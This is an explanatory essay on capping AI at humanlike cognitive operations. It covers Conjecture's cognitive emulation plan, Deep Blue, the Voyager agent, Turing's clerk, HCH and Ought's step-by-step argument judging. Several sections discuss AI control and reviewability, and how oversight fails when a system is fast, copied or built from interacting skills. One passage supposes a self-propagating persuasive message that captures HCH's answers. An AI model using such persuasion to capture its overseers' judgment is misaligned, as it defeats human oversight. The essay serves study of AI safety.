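# Capping AI systems at humanlike cognitive operations as a safety strategy

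## What the proposal asks for and four things it could mean

Capping AI systems at humanlike cognitive operations is a proposed way to make advanced AI safer. Developers would restrict a system's reasoning to steps that a person could take, or at least check. Many other safety proposals try instead to give a system good goals or to screen its outputs. Supporters hope that a system that reasons in familiar ways will make familiar kinds of mistakes, and that people already know a good deal about handling them.

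Most of the systems at issue run on language models, programs that take in text and produce more of it by predicting what comes next. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that such a model is a neural network, a large web of simple processing units, and that training adjusts the strength of the connections between them whenever the model makes a mistake. Nobody writes out the rules the model follows. Developers first train it on billions or trillions of examples. Later they often use reinforcement learning, which rewards desirable outputs and penalises undesirable ones. In mathematics and programming, the reward can depend only on whether the answer is correct. Training then strengthens whatever method yields correct answers, whether or not a person would recognise that method.

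An agent is a system that can act as well as answer questions. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) imagines a user who tells an agent to make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months, starting from $100,000. The agent would draw up a plan, search the web and spend the money under light supervision, but the instruction leaves out nearly everything the user cares about, such as which ways of making money are off limits. The alignment problem is the challenge of building agents that pursue their goals reliably and safely despite such gaps. Some researchers would avoid this problem by building tool AI, which gives people information or plans but has no goals of its own to act on. A limit on reasoning steps, by contrast, would leave a badly aligned system as it is and at best make the resulting problems easier to see and contain.

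### The argument from familiarity

Institutions, laws and everyday intuitions developed around human thinking. The argument for the cap is that if a machine thinks as people do, they can predict, check and limit it with what they already have.

To guard against mistakes, casinos rotate their dealers, hospital staff mark the limb before surgery, and accountants enter everything twice. Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, point out that human errors follow a pattern, which makes them easier to predict. They cluster at the edge of what someone knows and increase with tiredness, and a person who gets calculus wrong will often admit to not knowing calculus. The language models of January 2025 made errors at seemingly random points, and with full confidence. Newer models err less often, but Schneier and Sanders base their argument on how strange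 the errors are rather than how frequent. They also concede that some of the strangeness is humanlike. For example, rewording a question can change a model's answer, just as it can change people's answers in a poll.

Law has a similar history. Kolt observes that lawyers and economists developed the rules for agents, meaning people who act for others, with humans in mind. Employers steer employees with bonuses and penalties, which have little effect on a program that money doesn't motivate. Employers can also watch employees work, but this is much harder when the agent is faster than any supervisor and works in many places at once.

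Intuition may be the weakest of the three supports. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, asked people how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, showed them its response to a different question, and then asked again. They gathered 18,972 such judgements across 79 kinds of task. People generalised in predictable ways, but these did not match how the models performed. When the stakes were high, more capable models could do worse on the questions people would choose to give them, because a short exchange had left people overconfident. The paper includes an imaginary example of a model that can do multivariable calculus but fails at single-variable calculus. Few human students are like that, so a user who saw the model solve the harder problem would trust it with the easier one. The result shows that experience of people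 is a poor guide to at least some models, although the judgements all came from brief encounters, and someone who uses a model every day might learn how it behaves.

The AI company Conjecture turned these observations into a safety strategy in *Cognitive Emulation*, a post about its plan to build AI from understood parts that reproduce human ways of thinking. The company argues that normal laws will not work for very general AI because nobody can make such a system obey the limits that lawmakers took for granted. If a system is kept within those limits, the laws can work again. In a footnote, Conjecture attributes this benefit to experience with human cognition, not to people being safe by nature. It says our species knows roughly where human cognition does all right, and where the damage stays bounded when it does not. One reader objected in a comment that institutions made entirely of people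 go wrong too, citing companies racing to build AI. That is true, and it reduces the strategy's expected benefit, but the argument can survive the objection because it needs people to be better understood than the alternative, not well behaved.

It is harder to say which kind of human likeness would bring the benefit. Schneier and Sanders suggest penalising a model more heavily in training for unintelligible mistakes. That would change which errors the model makes but might leave its internal steps as strange as before. Kolt's worry about speed and scale would apply even to a machine that thought exactly as people do, because auditors could not keep up with a million copies of a conscientious clerk, each working at a thousand times a clerk's pace.

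### Four rules under one name

"Humanlike" could refer to any of four rules. The first would require every step to be performable, meaning a person could carry it out unaided in reasonable time. The second, a looser rule, would require every step to be followable, meaning a person could check it once shown it, even if no person would have found it. The third would require the system to use the same method a person would. The fourth would require only that the results be no better than a person's, whatever the method.

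The rules about steps and method are operation caps, which limit the kinds of reasoning steps a system may use. The rule about results is a capability ceiling, which limits what a system can achieve, whatever steps it uses. Neither limit implies the other, but they are easy to conflate. In the same post, Conjecture wants its systems to be "good at chess for the same reasons humans are", which is a cap, and wants to hold them to human-level capabilities, which is a ceiling. The company expects, perhaps correctly, that people will be able to keep systems they understand at that level.

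A mathematical discovery of July 2026 shows how large the gap can be between what humans can perform and what they can follow. In 1939 Ott-Heinrich Keller proposed the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns rules that turn one list of numbers into another by adding and multiplying. It says, roughly, that if such a rule stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, a second rule of the same type can undo it. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the company's language model Fable 5 found a rule in three dimensions that meets the condition but cannot be undone. This counterexample disproves the conjecture. The counterexample appeared on a Sunday afternoon, and *Mathematicians grapple with a ‘very rapid and very unsettling change’* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that it had been verified by the time the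 mathematician Kevin Buzzard woke up in London the next day.

So people could follow in a night what they had failed to find in 87 years, though the long failure is only evidence that the discovery was beyond an unaided person. A mathematician needs only to check the rule to confirm the counterexample, not to know how anyone found it. The counterexample therefore complies with a cap on followable steps if the cap covers only the finished answer, but the quick verification doesn't show whether the reasoning that led there would comply if the cap covered that too.

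A system can stay under a capability ceiling while using methods no person uses, even for simple addition. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) asked three mid-sized language models to add every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 99. The models got 77.2%, 80.5% and 98.0% of the sums right, which a careful schoolchild could match. But while a schoolchild adds the units, carries, and adds the tens, the models represent each number as a point on a kind of helix. One coordinate grows steadily with the number, while others go round in circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100. Adding is then like turning dials. On a dial with ten marks, moving 8 marks on from 7 lands on 5, the last digit of 15. The other coordinates distinguish 15 from 5, 25 and other numbers ending in 5.

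To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced a model's internal state for a number with the value their helix formula gave, and the replacement had most of the original's effect. The model does arithmetic no better than a person does, using a method nothing like a person's. That method might still count as followable, now that two researchers have explained it.

### Chess under each rule

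In 1997, IBM's purpose-built chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov 3.5 to 2.5. Deep Blue is a good test for the four rules because psychologists have measured how people choose chess moves, and its engineers published how it chose its own.

In *Chess Players' Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) gave 48 Swiss players the same position and up to half an hour to think aloud about it. On average, the twelve masters among them weighed 3.2 candidate moves, went through 58 positions at 4.8 a minute, and looked five half-moves ahead (a half-move is one turn by one side).

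Deep Blue was more thorough. *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) describes a search that branches through the possible moves, the replies to each, and so on. In three minutes the machine searched lines of play to a depth of about twelve half-moves and followed the forcing ones further. It scored the position at the end of each line by weighing features from a set of more than 8,000, including king safety, pawn structure and trapped pieces, which chess players also talk about. It then passed the scores back up the tree, assuming that each side would choose what was best for itself. The basic operation is to compare each line with the best one so far and keep the better of the two. Anyone can do that, and a patient person with the table of weights could score a position too.

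The problem is the number of comparisons Deep Blue made. IBM gives its speed as 200 million positions a second. Campbell and colleagues report that figure as typical of quiet positions, and an average of 126 million over the longer searches of the 1997 match. At the average rate, a three-minute search covers about 23 billion positions. A master examining 4.8 positions a minute, the rate Gobet reports, would need about 9,000 years to cover as many. That overstates the gap, because Gobet could count only the positions that players mentioned aloud. The American Physical Society (APS) credits Kasparov with about three positions a second. At that rate, he would have needed roughly 240 years of unbroken thought to examine as many positions as the machine did for a single move.

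A rule limiting AI systems to steps a human could perform would allow Deep Blue if it applied to each comparison separately, but forbid it if it applied to the whole search. Applied to whole computations, the rule would also forbid a large company's payroll run. Unless it also specifies how many steps a system may take, the rule either restricts almost nothing in these cases or rules out most uses of computers.

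Deep Blue only partly meets a cap that requires steps a person can follow. A person can play through the line it expected and see why it is sensible, but the claim that no other line was better rests on billions of positions that nobody will ever look at.

Whether the same-method rule forbids Deep Blue depends on how closely the methods have to match. Deep Blue looked ahead, judged positions and compared them, as masters do. Gobet was writing during a dispute over whether chess skill consists mainly of recognising patterns or of searching, though Gobet thought the opposition unwarranted. Some of the search models of human players resemble chess computers. People also think differently from one another. In the study, one master went through 177 positions and one weaker player went through 4.

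Suppose someone settles all this and writes a program that does exactly what a master does, examining three or four candidate moves and 58 positions, but in a thousandth of a second instead of eleven minutes. The program stays within the cap on method. But it can also play thousands of master-strength games at the same time, which no person can do, so it exceeds the capability ceiling.

The ceiling classifies the machines differently. An earlier Deep Blue lost to Kasparov in 1996 by 4 games to 2 while searching 50 to 100 million positions a second. If "a person" means the best person alive, that machine was within the ceiling, even though its search was about as far from human thought as its successor's. If "a person" means an average player, it was far above the ceiling. Before the rematch, the engineers more than doubled the number of chess chips and increased the number of features from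 about 6,400, but they spent most of their time tuning the scoring. The machine won a year later using the same kind of step, so an operation cap based on the kind of step would have treated both versions the same.

### An older project with other aims

People were building programs to think like humans long before AI safety was a field. The best-known early case is the General Problem Solver, which Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw developed in the late 1950s. The program compared its current state with its goal, chose a difference between them, and looked for an operation that would reduce it. If it could not yet apply the operation, its next goal was to make the operation applicable. *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?* (Dietrich, Fields and colleagues, 2024) cites the title of Newell and Simon's 1961 report on the program, "GPS, A program that simulates human thought".

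The purpose was scientific: a National Academy of Sciences memoir of Newell (2024) describes the work, from the autumn of 1955 onward, as an effort to understand the human mind by simulating it on a computer. A program's likeness to people was evidence for a theory of thinking. A program that solved the same problems faster by a method people don't use would have been useless as psychology, even if it was harmless. Gobet's figures for chess come from charts of spoken reasoning of a type that Newell and Simon devised.

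The science did not produce a complete description of human thinking. After the first burst of programs, according to the memoir, Newell turned more and more to the inflexibilities that kept them from becoming general. Dietrich and colleagues say outright that nobody knows how human intelligence works, at the level of either algorithms or neurons. They also think that copying it is the wrong goal, partly because a machine with a human psychology might suffer, and they would prefer AI that makes up for human weaknesses. The lack of a description is a problem for the same-method rule, because an engineer cannot hold a system to a method that nobody has written down. Caps on performable or followable steps require only a judgment about what a person can do or check, which can often be made without knowing how the person does it.

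## Assembling systems from parts people understand

Under Conjecture's cognitive emulation (CoEm) plan, proposed in February 2023, developers would divide mental work into small pieces, build a component that handles each piece roughly as a person would, and connect the components in ways people can read. They would not need a complete theory of how people reason. Conjecture wanted systems whose limits a developer could predict, and it hoped to use them to speed up research on aligning more powerful ones. It did not expect CoEm systems to share human values or to be safe without supervision.

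Connor Leahy, who co-founded Conjecture and ran it until 2026, calls this narrower problem control in *Conjecture* (2024), a review of the company's first two years. He uses the word to mean that developers know what a system can and cannot do, and that it does exactly what they tell it. He thought it was far harder to get a system to want what people want, and that nobody had a solution.

### Copying the reasoning and not the brain

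Conjecture wanted a system that its builders trust because they can see how it works. A physical emulation would instead reproduce a particular brain, neuron by neuron. People who think such a copy would be safe trust the copying process, because they expect a faithful scan to produce a copy that acts as the original person would. But nobody would understand the copy any better than they understand the original.

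It therefore proposed logical emulation, which reproduces the steps of a person's thinking at the level of detail someone might use to describe them. Engineers can choose how to implement each step, whether with a neural network or ordinary code, as long as its outputs and effects match what a human mind would logically do and nothing unaccounted for happens in the background. Programmers call a component leaky when details it should hide affect the result.

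The rule that a machine must use the same method as a person becomes much looser if "add these two numbers" counts as one step. Language models that add by moving numbers around a helix would then be acceptable in principle, because the rule would not cover how they carry out that step. They fail in practice because they get some sums wrong, and someone who knows only that the component adds could not predict which ones.

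The approach depends on how large a step may be, and Conjecture gave no rule for choosing the size. If "write a business plan" counts as a single step, an entire language model could perform it, and the emulation achieves nothing. But if the largest permitted step is comparing two digits, writing the plan will take an impractical number of components.

Conjecture used the word "Magic" for computation that works although nobody knows how. This includes most of modern machine learning. It also includes much of human intuition, so even a perfect record of a person's reasoning would have gaps. A doctor may explain a diagnosis step by step until they reach "she just looked ill", and an engineer reproducing that step would need a component that nobody understands. Conjecture accepted that some Magic was unavoidable, but wanted to use as little as possible and to record where each piece was and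 why it was there.

The model for this was Rust, a programming language that by default protects programmers from certain memory errors. Programmers have to label any code that goes outside those protections "unsafe", so reviewers know where to look first when something goes wrong with memory.

Conjecture also offered a test of whether developers had built a CoEm. If the system replaces a person in any arrangement that relies on people, the arrangement should carry on much as before. For example, a firm where one clerk enters payments and another checks them should still work if the system replaces one of the clerks. The test measures only behaviour, so an opaque model that copied the clerk closely enough would also pass, at least until something unusual happened. Passing therefore doesn't confirm that the emulation succeeded, though the test can reveal a failed one. It would be even less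 reliable for a system that is much faster than a clerk and easy to copy.

Conjecture wanted to keep people's ability to work hard on almost any goal, even finishing a video game slightly faster. It expected to remove most emotions, values and desires, which it thought were largely separable from thinking. But a clerk told to pay a fake supplier may refuse out of conscience or fear of prison, while a system that does exactly what its users tell it would pay. Replacing the clerk would remove a safeguard that the firm may not know it has, so a CoEm that reliably obeys its users could fail Conjecture's own test.

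According to *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, an online digest of his interviews and writings, Leahy acknowledged that a cognitive emulation (CoEm) would not meet the stronger standard of staying safe when its user gives a harmful instruction. Conjecture hoped to replace the risk that systems are misaligned with the risk that people misuse them, as its *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) explains.

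### Small blocks that never fail

The same introduction contrasts the design with what Conjecture considered the default path, in which a developer trains the most general and powerful model it can, turns it into an agent, and gives it open access to tools. Conjecture instead wanted to build libraries of "AI macros", which would be reliable routines for tasks a person could do, each supported by models trained for that purpose. Users would be able to read and edit the sequence of steps. For each new kind of task, a system with a person in the loop would build a new module instead of leaving an agent to work out its own solution.

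By early 2024 the company had settled on hybrids of language models and ordinary software. Leahy describes breaking a task into primitive building blocks, then getting a model to perform each block through further training, artificially generated examples, and surrounding code that controls what the model sees and does. The blocks would combine into more complex tasks. He says these systems could perform the blocks "with perfect accuracy", and that a CoEm that could do a task once could repeat it any number of times. It might write worse poetry than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, but it would complete a list of ten simple tasks in order every time.

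Small errors compound in a system like this. If each block works 99% of the time and failures are independent, a chain of ten blocks succeeds about 90% of the time, and a chain of a hundred about 37%. The design therefore needs blocks almost as perfect as Leahy claimed, but he published no measurements with the claim. Even perfect blocks would only carry out the instructions as written, so someone would still have to write sensible instructions.

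### A programming language for mixed systems

In December 2024, Leahy and Alfour (2024) published the fullest account of how to build a CoEm, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI*, which sets out five phases of work. (Gabriel Alfour also co-founded the company.) They define cognitive software as anything you could write on a sheet of paper and reasonably expect an intern to get done, but could not yet write as ordinary code. They criticize developers for now producing such software by training one enormous network and testing it as a whole. With ordinary code, a tester can check each part in isolation.

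The roadmap also argues that readable parts make it easier to assign blame. Suppose someone at Facebook adds a line of code that lowers the popularity of an ethnic minority's posts by 10%. A court could find the line, the person who wrote it and the managers who approved it, and clear everyone else. If a trained network does the same thing, there is no such line, and the company can blame the algorithm. This is perhaps the roadmap's best argument for readable parts, because it holds even if the parts are nothing like human thought.

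The first phase is to build infrastructure. Leahy and Alfour say that poor tools for running and deploying software had slowed their researchers more than a lack of ideas. They built a service called Tactics, which lets a programmer call a language model from within a program and store the answer like any other value. In their example, one line asks for a random fluffy mammal. The model's choice of an otter is Magic, but anybody can see where the program calls the model and what happens to the answer.

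The second phase is a programming language, CTAC (for Cognitive Tactics), described as halfway between ordinary code and written instructions to a model. The idea comes from Ltac, a language for directing Coq, a program that helps mathematicians write proofs and checks them. In Ltac, a user can attempt a step with the single word "try", and if the step fails, Coq restores the proof to its earlier state. In most languages, the programmer would have to track everything the failed step might have changed to undo it.

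Leahy and Alfour wanted equally short commands for handling problems that arise when a program relies on a language model. One would choose the most relevant routine within set limits. Another would check the record of the program's recent actions and pause the program if a person should take a look. They also considered a "reify" command, which would turn such a record into a new reusable routine. The pausing command would be a safeguard, but a language model would presumably decide when to pause, in which case the safeguard would itself rely on Magic. In December 2024 they called CTAC an early proof of concept, far from complete.

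### What is open to view in a Minecraft agent

The third phase broadens a system by adding more and more simple skills while keeping track of what it can do. Leahy and Alfour's example is Voyager, an agent that uses GPT-4 to play the building game Minecraft and was one of their early inspirations. It is also the clearest illustration of what this style of engineering can and cannot reveal.

Suppose the agent needs a chest. Through a series of prompts, GPT-4 writes a short JavaScript program that sends commands to the game, so GPT-4 never controls the character directly. The agent saves the program as a skill called "craftChest.js". GPT-4 can then write new programs for harder tasks that call the old one, so what the agent learns is stored in a folder of files rather than in the strengths of a neural network's connections.

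People can inspect such an agent's code before it runs. In "mineCoalOre.js", for example, a reviewer can see which commands the program will send, under what conditions, and which other skills it relies on. Someone can also watch the program as it runs, stop it if necessary, and read the record of what happened afterwards. If the character digs straight down into lava, a programmer can trace the fatal command to a line in a file and correct it, which wouldn't be possible with a network trained to press the keys itself.

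The process GPT-4 used to write the file is still hidden. People can't tell from reading "mineCoalOre.js" why the model wrote this program and not another, what it would have written if the task had been worded differently, or whether its next skill will be any good. As with the Jacobian counterexample, a cap limiting AI to steps people can follow would allow Voyager only if the cap applied to just the finished product.

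Readable programs are still worth having because the agent can act only through files, so a reviewer can block an action by rejecting its file. Leahy and Alfour imagine a more general version that uses the keyboard and mouse of an ordinary computer. They say it would be quite unsafe by default, since nothing would limit what it might learn to do. But they think it would take little to make it manageable, because people and automatic tools can check the programs for complexity and readability before they run, and people could even write the skills themselves.

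In Voyager's skill folder, Leahy and Alfour found sensible skills such as crafting a chest, but also "catchFiveFishSafely.js", "mineCopperOreWithStonePickaxe.js" and "mineFiveCoalOresV2.js". A competent programmer would write one mining skill and let the user specify the ore, tool and quantity, but the agent wrote a new skill for each case. Each file might be readable, but a folder of thousands would be too much to follow, and a reviewer who has to approve that many near-duplicates will probably stop reading. Leahy and Alfour call this the key problem for the third phase to solve. They suggest better debugging tools, stricter rules for combining skills, and a revival of old measures of program complexity.

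### Teaching a model one fact at a time

Files are a poor way to store some abilities. The model may have to act quickly, without first consulting what Leahy and Alfour call the equivalent of 17 post-its. A writing style is hard to write as code, and some facts need to be in the model itself because it uses them in everything it does. The fourth phase would therefore change the model, in a more controlled way than feeding it data and hoping it learns the right things.

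In a procedure called deliberate teaching, a developer adds one piece of knowledge, checks whether the model has learned it, and looks at how it interacts with what the model already knew. The developer reverses the change if the model draws unintended conclusions, for example by learning about human psychology from the comments programmers leave in their code.

This is difficult with existing models because nobody knows what they already contain. Leahy and Alfour's most ambitious idea, the empty language model, is meant to avoid this problem. Developers would first train a model only on patterns, with no facts. It might learn how sentences and arguments fit together without learning that Paris is the capital of France. Developers would then add the facts needed for a particular use one by one, such as facts about invoices for an accounting model, and record what they added and what the model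 generalised from it. If this worked, the accounting model would know nothing about viruses.

Conjecture did not build such a system. The roadmap cites cost as the reason, and Leahy told a reader that he meant computing power and staff. He could not afford the computers needed even to begin research on training models from scratch. One sceptical reader thought the real shortage was of theory, and another suggested that a doctoral student with two graphics processors might make some progress.

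The sceptics have a point, because it isn't clear that patterns and facts can be separated. To use the word "doctor" correctly, a model has to learn that doctors treat patients, that patients are often ill, and that illness is unwelcome. These are facts about the world, and a model that learns English picks up many of them along with the grammar. Perhaps a rough separation would be enough for many purposes, but a small experiment on an artificial language could have helped to find out before anybody paid for a full-sized model.

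Conjecture instead worked on fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing model. It aimed to teach the model a set of facts or instructions and predict how the model would generalise from them. Leahy and Alfour called this agenda highly speculative and reported significant progress on it, but gave no results. Fine-tuning also starts with a model whose contents are unknown, which is the problem the empty model was supposed to avoid.

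The fifth phase is emulation itself, and the roadmap has surprisingly little about it. The main example is the tricks mathematicians use to attack difficult proofs. They share these mostly by word of mouth, though people have studied a few closely enough to write them down in detail. A major milestone for CoEm would be to study and write down many such intuitions systematically, so that software could reuse them. Leahy and Alfour expect this to work like teaching, with experts and systems correcting each other. They defer the questions of what human cognition is and how to achieve it in software.

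So the work that would make a system humanlike comes last and is the least specified. Nothing in the earlier phases requires a component to think as people do. A team that completed all four phases would have a system of readable programs and carefully taught models. People could follow much of what it did, even if it did nothing the way a person would.

### Objections and replies

Many readers of the 2023 proposal wanted to know how to build such a system. Kristian Freed (2023), in *A response to Conjecture's CoEm proposal*, observed that Conjecture had said little beyond dividing a system into smaller modules that communicate in ways people can inspect. In his own example, the model that plans the work is deliberately not trained on code, so it has to describe the software it needs in plain English for a person or a specialised model to write. A commenter on the original post thought it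 listed desirable properties but was not a research agenda.

Conjecture had deliberately withheld details, arguing that most other developers were racing to build AI as powerful and general as possible. Secrecy may have been the responsible choice, but it left outsiders with nothing to test. The roadmap later partly addressed this by describing a language and ways to store and review skills, all of which others could try, but it did not describe a component that reasons like a person.

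Other readers doubted that people are good models for safe machines. Human minds are hard to read and easy to mislead, and one commenter asked how engineers could make a system safe for the same reasons that people are safe without knowing those reasons. Another commenter replied that a CoEm would be far easier to control than a person, because engineers could open it up and edit it, wipe its memory, restore it to an earlier state, and run it through the same situation thousands of times. Engineers can do all of this with an ordinary language model too, so these advantages over people are not a reason to make software humanlike.

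The deepest objection is that understanding every part of a system does not mean understanding the whole. For example, an office system might have two skills that anyone can read. One moves old contracts to an archive, and the other frees up space by deleting files that nobody has opened for a year. Both are sensible, and a reviewer would quickly approve either. Together they delete the firm's contracts a year after someone last opened them. A system with a thousand skills has almost half a million pairs to check, and some accidents involve three skills.

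Three readers who wrote up their questions about the proposal raised a related problem about predicting what a system will later be able to do. Someone who fully understood a two-year-old's brain could say what the child can do now, but not what the same person will be able to do at thirty. A system that keeps writing new skills poses the same difficulty, and Leahy and Alfour's favourite example is such a system.

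In a discussion of the roadmap, Leahy answered that CoEm does not have to solve every such problem. If developers cannot ensure that a system will behave, they can decline to build it and build something they can vouch for instead. Good engineering often works this way, but the developers have to recognise when they have stopped understanding the system. The archive example is dangerous because everyone involved would feel sure that they understood it. The tools proposed for the third phase might catch such cases. Software engineers have worked on how parts interact for decades, and aeroplanes fly safely on software as a result, but software has failed often enough elsewhere that complacency would be a mistake.

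Labelling the language model at the centre of the system as Magic shows reviewers where the uncertainty lies but doesn't limit what the model might do. Voyager's folder is full of code, but GPT-4 wrote it, so counting lines would overstate how much of the system's intelligence people understood. Leahy told a reader that language models were only a stand-in and that a better component might replace them. He also said that no theory yet predicts which problems need a neural network and which can be solved with ordinary code. Until one does, he would use as much code as possible and keep the network's part small. This advice is sensible and developers could follow it now, but it leaves open how small the network's part can get before the system stops being useful.

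A reader pointed out that developers often give up readability to gain capability, and asked why CoEm's developers would be any different. Leahy replied that anyone who did so would no longer be following the approach, and that the choice is more political than technical. Conjecture had conceded from the start that its path was slower. Leahy's reply is fair as far as it goes, but it means that the design cannot stop its developers from giving up readability.

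Leahy was blunter in a 2023 interview that Freed quotes. He expected that making a CoEm superhumanly intelligent would be a straightforward matter of "changing variables", and that it would be fatal. He considered a CoEm safe only if a responsible user followed the exact protocol. He would have liked to use one to produce enormous wealth and offer it to others in return for not building AGI, meaning AI as generally capable as people. Freed compared the result to a genie in handcuffs, in a vault guarded by "the good guys". Freed also worried that once a working CoEm existed, others would copy the architecture and leave out the caution. On Leahy's account, somebody would have to keep the human-level limit in place, and understanding the parts would mainly help that person see where the limit was.

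### How the work ended

Conjecture launched in 2022 with seven people in a London coworking space. Most of its founders and early staff came from EleutherAI, a volunteer group that had built large language models and released them for anyone to use. According to *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs* (June 2023), the company received about $10 million in 2022, mainly from commercial investors, and released an automatic transcription product, Verbalize, in early 2023. Leahy writes that the company tried several other lines of safety research and spent many months on dead ends, and that the first ideas for CoEm took shape in late summer 2022. By February 2024 the company had 20 people, was "all in on CoEm", and was working with its first business customers.

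Leahy thought that making systems safer would also help sell them, since businesses want systems that do what they are told. Conjecture later advertised for partners to use Tactics, which its product page called "the foundation of Cognitive Emulation". But a company that depends on customers has to sell what they will buy now, and the parts of the plan most relevant to safety were also the most speculative and the furthest from being ready to sell.

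In March 2026, Leahy announced in an essay, *Conjecture: A Retrospective*, that the project was ending. *Lessons from Connor Leahy*, a digest, reports him as saying that it had ended after a change of product, which the digest dates to 2025. The digest's compiler, without quoting Leahy, treats the change as an example of how funding constraints and commercial competition can redirect safety research. The digest also reports from the retrospective that Leahy had come to think technical progress was not enough, because technology had advanced faster than the institutions needed to manage it.

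The digest mentions no experiment in which the design failed, and a company can close for many reasons unrelated to whether its ideas work. The closure is weak evidence about demand for this kind of product in 2025, and weaker evidence about the design. The empty language model was never built for lack of money, and Conjecture never published a description of a humanlike component that others could test.

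Leahy became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. He now wants governments to agree on an international ban and enforce it through monitoring. Such a ban would limit how capable AI systems can be rather than which cognitive operations they can use.

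## What many human-sized steps add up to

A developer could build a system entirely from steps a person can perform and still not know what the system will be able to do. Mathematicians understood why before electronic computers existed.

### A clerk with enough paper

In 1936 Alan Turing set out to define what it means to calculate by following rules. He imagined a clerk with a pencil and a strip of squared paper. The clerk can see only a few squares at once and has only a limited number of possible states of mind. The symbols in view and the current state of mind determine what the clerk writes or erases, which way to move along the paper, and the next state of mind. Turing argued that such a clerk, given enough paper and time, can calculate anything anyone can calculate by rule. He also showed that a single list of rules is enough for all these calculations, because the clerk can read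 the instructions for each one off the paper.

The clerk can calculate anything an electronic computer can, but much more slowly. The clerk could therefore run a language model by hand, and a child could learn to do each step. If a cap applies to each step separately and permits the clerk's steps, it permits every program that anyone could write.

The clerk would be far too slow. A language model stores what it has learned in numbers called parameters, and it writes in tokens, which are pieces of text about the length of a short word. To produce a token, a typical model multiplies each parameter by another number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations per parameter. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 200 billion operations per token. At one operation a second, without sleeping, the clerk would take about 6,300 years to produce one token.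 The real time would be longer, since few people can multiply two long decimals in a second.

If eight billion people could divide the work perfectly, each would do 25 operations per token. At one operation per second, they would produce a token in 25 seconds and a 500-token page in about three and a half hours, but none of them would know why the page contained those words.

As with Deep Blue, "performable" means little without a limit on the number of steps, and that limit has to cover the steps of everyone involved. The obvious remedy is to group the clerk's tiny steps into larger ones that a person could understand and judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post about the theory of checking AI systems, gives a reason to think this is always possible in principle. Whatever an AI does is a computation, and human judgment is presumably one too. According to a widely held thesis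 in computer science, one general-purpose method of computing can imitate another with at most a polynomial slowdown, so a job that takes *n* steps with one method takes at most some fixed power of *n* with the other. Anything an AI works out should therefore have a version in human-sized steps.

But a polynomial slowdown can be enormous. If the human version squares the number of steps, a million steps become a trillion, and a person judging one step a second would need almost 32,000 years. The post concedes this, noting that a model may have picked up a shortcut from its training data and that a justification people could follow might be as long as the data itself.

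### People who consult copies of themselves

Suppose that each step is a stretch of ordinary thinking instead of arithmetic. Paul Christiano described a thought experiment of this kind in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018), having first posted it in 2016. HCH stands for the full title, which includes HCH. A man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh is therefore consulting a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end.

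Christiano offered HCH as the most precise definition he knew of "a human's enlightened judgment", though he admitted it had plenty of problems. Nobody can build it as described. A buildable version would replace the copies of Hugh with a model's predictions of what he would say, and it could be no more capable than that model.

One reader asked how the process ever stops. If Hugh passes his question to the machine, so does every copy, and nobody answers it. Another reader replied with an example from mathematics. Hugh cannot prove a conjecture, but he sees that he could if he had three smaller results, so he asks the machine for each of them. The copy working on the first may ask for three smaller results still. If the pieces keep getting easier, a copy eventually receives one it can prove directly, and the answers pass back up to Hugh. This is factored cognition, in which people solve a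 large task by splitting it into pieces, with each person seeing only one.

A reader proposed a tree of people ten levels deep, in which each person has one day to think and can put ten questions to the level below. Christiano guessed that it could do something like "go from no calculus to general relativity", at least if people could pass along references to longer material. He added that most people were less optimistic. The reader pointed out that a day isn't enough to become fluent in calculus.

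The tree contains about 1.1 billion days of thought, or three million years. That should be enough labour, since physicists got from calculus to general relativity in about 250 years. The difficulty is that everyone in the tree starts fresh in the morning and stops in the evening, but somebody near the top may need years of study to recognise a correct theory of gravity when someone lower down produces it. The central question is whether notes from other people can replace those years of study, and reasoning alone has not settled it.

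Even when a human can perform every step, how much a workforce accomplishes depends greatly on the size of the steps. If the same people spent their day doing a language model's arithmetic, at one operation a second around the clock, they would complete 96 trillion operations. That is enough for a model with 100 billion parameters to produce 480 tokens, or about a page. Christiano guesses that the same workforce could instead rediscover modern physics.

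HCH meets the strictest rule about steps, since Hugh performs every one of them. Christiano thinks it could far exceed anything Hugh could do alone, while sceptics think it would be feeble, and we can't tell who is right by inspecting the steps.

Trusting Hugh also wouldn't be enough to make HCH trustworthy. The reader who had proposed the ten levels pointed out that the definition may have several solutions, some of them strange. For example, there might be a message so persuasive that any Hugh who reads it repeats it. A machine that always returned that message would then answer exactly as Hugh would. Christiano agreed that the definition doesn't pick out a single system unless the chain of questions eventually ends, and that ruling out the bad solutions would take work.

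### Judging arguments one step at a time

Factored cognition can be tested without AI. In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020), the research group Ought tried a small version with human participants to find out whether people who each see one step of an argument can jointly tell whether its conclusion is true.

An expert read one of Roger Ebert's film reviews and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. Some claims were true and others false, and the expert had to be at least 90% sure which. The expert then argued for the claim even if it was false. In the fullest version of the argument, subclaims supported the main claim, and short quotations from the review supported each subclaim. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step.

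Some judges saw the quotations and a single subclaim, and estimated how likely the subclaim was to be true. Others saw the subclaims and the main claim, and estimated how likely the main claim was if all the subclaims were true. None of the judges read the review itself. At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed.

The analysis covered 49 arguments and 2,722 judgments. People who saw only the main claim couldn't guess the answers better than chance. With two-level arguments, the method classified 69% of claims correctly, accepting 10 of the 24 true claims and 1 of the 25 false ones. With one-level arguments, in which the quotations directly supported the main claim, it classified 65% correctly.

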